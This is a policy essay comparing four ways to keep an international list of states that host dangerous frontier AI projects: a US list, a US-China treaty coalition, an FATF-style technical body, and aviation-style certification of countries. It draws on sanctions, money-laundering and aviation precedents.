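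Neither the United States nor China, the leading hosts of AI work, has shown any wish to let outsiders judge its developers. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. China has been more welcoming to international bodies, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. But it presented the organisation as a way to share AI and coordinate rules, which is different from letting inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

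### A list kept by Washington

An American list modelled on the terrorism list would leave out the United States, because the terrorism statutes apply only to foreign countries. One reasonable defence is that the US government does not need sanctions to stop a project in California, because it can pass a law, send inspectors or go to court. A list is for projects it cannot reach in those ways.

The defence works only if the United States holds its own developers to the standard it applies abroad. If it listed a country for hosting a project that would be legal in California, other governments could fairly conclude that the list protected American companies from competition, since almost any AI listing would help an American developer by weakening a foreign one. The terrorism list does not raise this suspicion because no American industry gains when a foreign government stops sheltering an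 armed group.

Allies would probably stay off the list too, as Pakistan stayed off the terrorism list. Officials might be similarly patient with Britain or the United Arab Emirates over a risky AI project, but a Chinese project of the same kind would give them both security and commercial reasons to act.

An AI list kept this way would have little influence abroad. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to give up sales because of an American finding they could not check. China could also publish a list of its own and put the United States at the top, citing the fears of American employees.

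### What a partial list could still do

A list that left out the largest hosts might still deter smaller ones. Suppose Congress required a licence for frontier training, and a company responded by planning to move its engineers to a small country with no AI rules. The threat of a listing would give that country's government a reason to turn the company away. A small country is also likely to depend more on American chips, banks and trade than China does, so the penalties would hurt it more.

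MIRI makes a similar case for an international agreement that some countries refuse to join. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could greatly help a non-member country by moving there. Member governments could forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, and pay former AI developers to do safer work. They could also ban imports of AI services from non-member countries, so that a company would lose customers by moving to one. Any chips that non-members already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

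But MIRI's argument is for a coalition that includes both the United States and China, and it is much weaker for a list kept by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped frontier development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A list of small host states would therefore guard against a fairly distant danger while the leading developers continued their work.

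The list would also have little to deter until the United States had strict rules at home, because a company that can legally do the work in California has no reason to move abroad. It would make more sense as a way to stop companies from evading a domestic law than as a substitute for one.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit AI development everywhere, including in the two leading hosts, the United States and China. These two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would approve inspections and oversee a technical body. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would get a seat on the council only if the existing members agreed.

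Countries outside the treaty would face two kinds of penalty. They would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment simply because they had not joined, since members would normally refuse to sell to them. This would apply even to a country with no AI projects at all. If there were also credible evidence that a country was working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, members could impose:

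- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- restrictions on its assets
- visa bans

They could also appeal to the UN Security Council. If all this failed, or in an emergency, the treaty would allow cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and even military strikes on the project.

Members would face penalties too. If the council found that a member had broken the treaty, it could order more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

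The treaty's trigger is clearer than any in the terrorism statutes. The treaty would treat any unauthorised development that broke its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended. This would make enforcement easier, but it would be harsh on a country that broke the compute limit while training a translation system.

The draft also sets fairly definite exit rules for the harshest measures. Cyber and military action would have to stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended, or once the target had verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips involved. The country taking the action could also decide for itself that the threat had passed. The draft has no comparable procedure for lifting economic sanctions, which may be the more common penalty.

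The treaty only partly addresses the self-listing problem. Council decisions require consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Each would rely mainly on intelligence for protection against the other, running its own checks and receiving everything the technical body learned. If China caught the United States cheating, it could leave the treaty or take protective action on its own, and the council would review that action only afterwards. The threat of such a response gives both countries a strong reason to comply, but it could also turn a disputed inspection into a military crisis.

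Other governments might accept this arrangement because it would restrain the two countries they have most reason to worry about. They might just as easily resent two governments setting the rules for everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that there was no political will for their treaty. MIRI's *Summary* suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by direct lines between officials and advance notice of major training runs.

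### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a technical body can run a list. The G7 group of rich democracies set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and works with regional bodies that cover most other countries. It cannot impose fines or sanctions itself, and its power comes from how governments and banks respond to its lists.

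Experts from other governments first review the country. They compare its laws with 40 published recommendations, then judge how well its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers. A country that scores badly enough usually has a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF puts it on the "grey list" and agrees on an action plan with deadlines. The country comes off after it completes the plan and a visiting team confirms the changes. The FATF puts the most serious cases on a separate "black list" and asks its members to take protective measures against those countries.

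Researchers have found that grey-listing harms a country's economy. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of annual economic output. An earlier study of international bank messages by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that the number of payments high-risk countries received fell by up to 10 per cent after listing, but the number they sent did not change. The two studies measure different things, and listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

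The lists also lead countries to change their laws. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to adopt proper laws against financing terrorism, and she attributed this largely to pressure from banks and investors. The FATF therefore gets much of its power from over-compliance, which made the effects of Syria's terrorism listing hard to control. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it, so the FATF also needs its 11 outcomes, which measure how well a country's system works in practice.

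The grey list kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides better evidence of influence over Pakistan than the terrorism list can. The FATF grey-listed Pakistan in June 2018. In February 2020, days before an FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. Saeed had founded Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and had spent years moving in and out of detention. The grey list was not the only pressure on Pakistan, which was also seeking foreign loans.

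The same case supports the charge of political bias. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its action plan, but the FATF kept it on the list and gave it a second plan. The next month India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, credited his government with keeping Pakistan there. Pakistan left the list in October 2022 after completing both plans. The second plan came from a separate review that had found real weaknesses, so India did not simply invent it. But Pakistan still had good reason to feel cheated, because it had nearly finished the first plan when it was given the second.

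Critics also say that the FATF treats poor countries more harshly than rich ones. In February 2025, 14 of the 25 countries on the grey list were African. The United States has never been on it, although the FATF's 2016 review gave it the lowest grade for knowing who really owns American companies. The FATF can answer that the United States scored well enough elsewhere to avoid meeting the threshold for listing. It has also listed Iceland, Malta and Turkey, all of which had Western allies that could have protected them. In October 2024 it changed its rules to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries more time.

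The FATF judges how well a country controls dirty money rather than how much passes through it, so a major financial centre like the United States can pass. An AI body could likewise judge whether a government licensed frontier training, inspected data centres and punished violations. The United States could then host the world's most powerful models and stay off the list, provided it supervised them well. This would make the list easier for it to accept and would reward the behaviour other countries want from it. But good supervision might not be enough if nobody knows how to control the models.

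Some researchers already grade countries in roughly this way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts them into five tiers according to their rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The top two tiers require regulatory action as well as rules. The paper also assesses whether countries recognise each other's certificates and can enforce rules across borders. But it relies on public searches, which are a poor way to find out whether an inspector ever visits a data centre, whereas a body with the FATF's powers could send people to ask.

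Military AI would be harder to assess. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security, partly because governments often don't publish their rules in those areas. An outsider can't tell whether such a government has secret rules or none. A technical body would have this problem with every country that ran a military AI project, and the most capable hosts are the most likely to run one.

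### Aviation-safety ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a rating system that other countries mostly accept. Since 1992 it has checked whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly. It rates each country, rather than each airline, as either meeting or failing the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Airlines from a country that fails usually cannot add flights to the United States, and those that do not already fly there cannot start.

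The FAA penalises airlines whose government supervises them badly, even those with good records. This closely resembles listing a state for the private projects it hosts. But the FAA's penalty is narrow, its connection to the danger is obvious, and a government plainly has the right to decide which planes enter its airspace.

The FAA has also given failing ratings to friendly countries. It downgraded Israel in December 2008 and restored its rating almost four years later. It downgraded Mexico, one of the largest American trading partners, in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after Mexico had worked through the problems. The FAA could make these decisions because the downgrades implied nothing worse than weak supervision by either government and did not trigger a long series of other penalties.

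The United States is also subject to outside checks, because ICAO audits its system and other countries control their own airspace. Trager and colleagues note that China and the European Union have related rules for foreign aviation. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did. They could protect passengers from a failure of American supervision without putting the United States on a list.

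AI lacks some of the features that make this work. A plane has to land, but someone can send a model across a border in hours or use it from abroad. Barring a country's AI products from the American market would not stop a terrorist from using them elsewhere.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues proposed applying the aviation model to AI through a new International AI Organization. It would certify countries rather than companies, checking both that they had adopted its standards and that they could enforce them. One version of the standards would require a government to license:

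- models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP
- the companies that train them
- data centres above a set size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

A licensed data centre would have to account for its chips, protect models from theft, and refuse to serve unlicensed companies. A developer planning a large training run would have to tell the regulator in advance which data and chips it would use, and assess the model's risks. A government that lacked the staff to monitor its companies could ask the new organisation to do it, which would help the weak host states that a sanctions list tends to punish. That government would still have to impose any fines itself.

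Countries without a certificate would lose access to markets. Certified countries could refuse to sell them AI chips and could ban imports of products they made with AI. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that sold chips to an uncertified ally would risk losing its own certificate. Countries would normally enforce the restrictions without a new political decision each time. But if one or two countries with large markets left the scheme, others might also stop enforcing the rules.

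The import ban would be very hard to apply to ordinary goods. Suppose a German carmaker used a downloaded Chinese model to write part of its cars' brake software, and China had no certificate. A literal ban would cover the car, but a customs officer could not tell which model the engineers had used. A ban on AI services would be easier to enforce, because officials could identify the company selling them.

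*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. The agency would grow out of cooperation between government AI safety institutes. Governments would start with a register of individual chips, then move on to random audits. The small number of chip suppliers would make this easier than controlling nuclear exports, where each sensitive good has between six and 59 manufacturers.

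Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms or training methods meant that frontier AI no longer needed enormous amounts of compute. China's own chip industry is another gap in the plan.

Under certification, a host country would have to show that it supervises AI properly before it received the chips. No official would have to accuse it of doing something dangerous and prove it, as a sanctions list requires. This suits a technology whose dangers are hard to prove from outside. But many harmless countries would also have to pay for regulators or outside monitoring before they could buy chips for hospitals and universities.

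The self-listing problem would come back when someone had to assess the United States and China. Trager and colleagues expected powerful countries to disagree over the new organisation and to worry that its inspectors would steal their companies' secrets. They suggested giving the most advanced AI states more say on the board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while keeping seats for others. That might persuade the leading hosts to join, but it would also give them more influence over their own assessments, and other countries would have less reason to trust certificates from a board those hosts dominated.

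No government is known to have adopted either plan. In April 2026 Ansari still described the Secure Chips Agreement as a proposal, alongside treaties modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest, because it let some countries earn more chips by signing agreements on security. But the United States alone set the terms, and then abandoned them. It could probably revive such conditions without a treaty, but it would have to submit its own developers to the same assessment for other countries to accept the conditions as fair.

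### The four keepers compared

Of the four designs, certification has the best balance in theory, but it gives up some control over China. The coalition is the only one that would directly stop dangerous training in both leading hosts, but it is also the hardest to agree on.

| Keeper | Trigger | Penalty | Exit | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Vague unless Congress sets technical criteria | Strong against small hosts, weaker against China | Uncertain, because a later president could relist | Poor, because it exempts itself and could spare allies |
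| US-China coalition | Clear compute limits, though they catch some harmless work | Very strong, with a risk of war | Clear for military action, less clear for sanctions | Mixed, because both leaders accept limits but can veto findings |
| Technical body like the FATF | Clear published standards | Moderate, and dependent on how governments and companies react | Good, if the body does not add new demands | Fairly good, though powerful members have more influence |
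| Certification | Clear published standards | Strong for countries that need imported chips | Good, because a country can apply again after fixing its faults | Good only if outsiders also assess the leading hosts |
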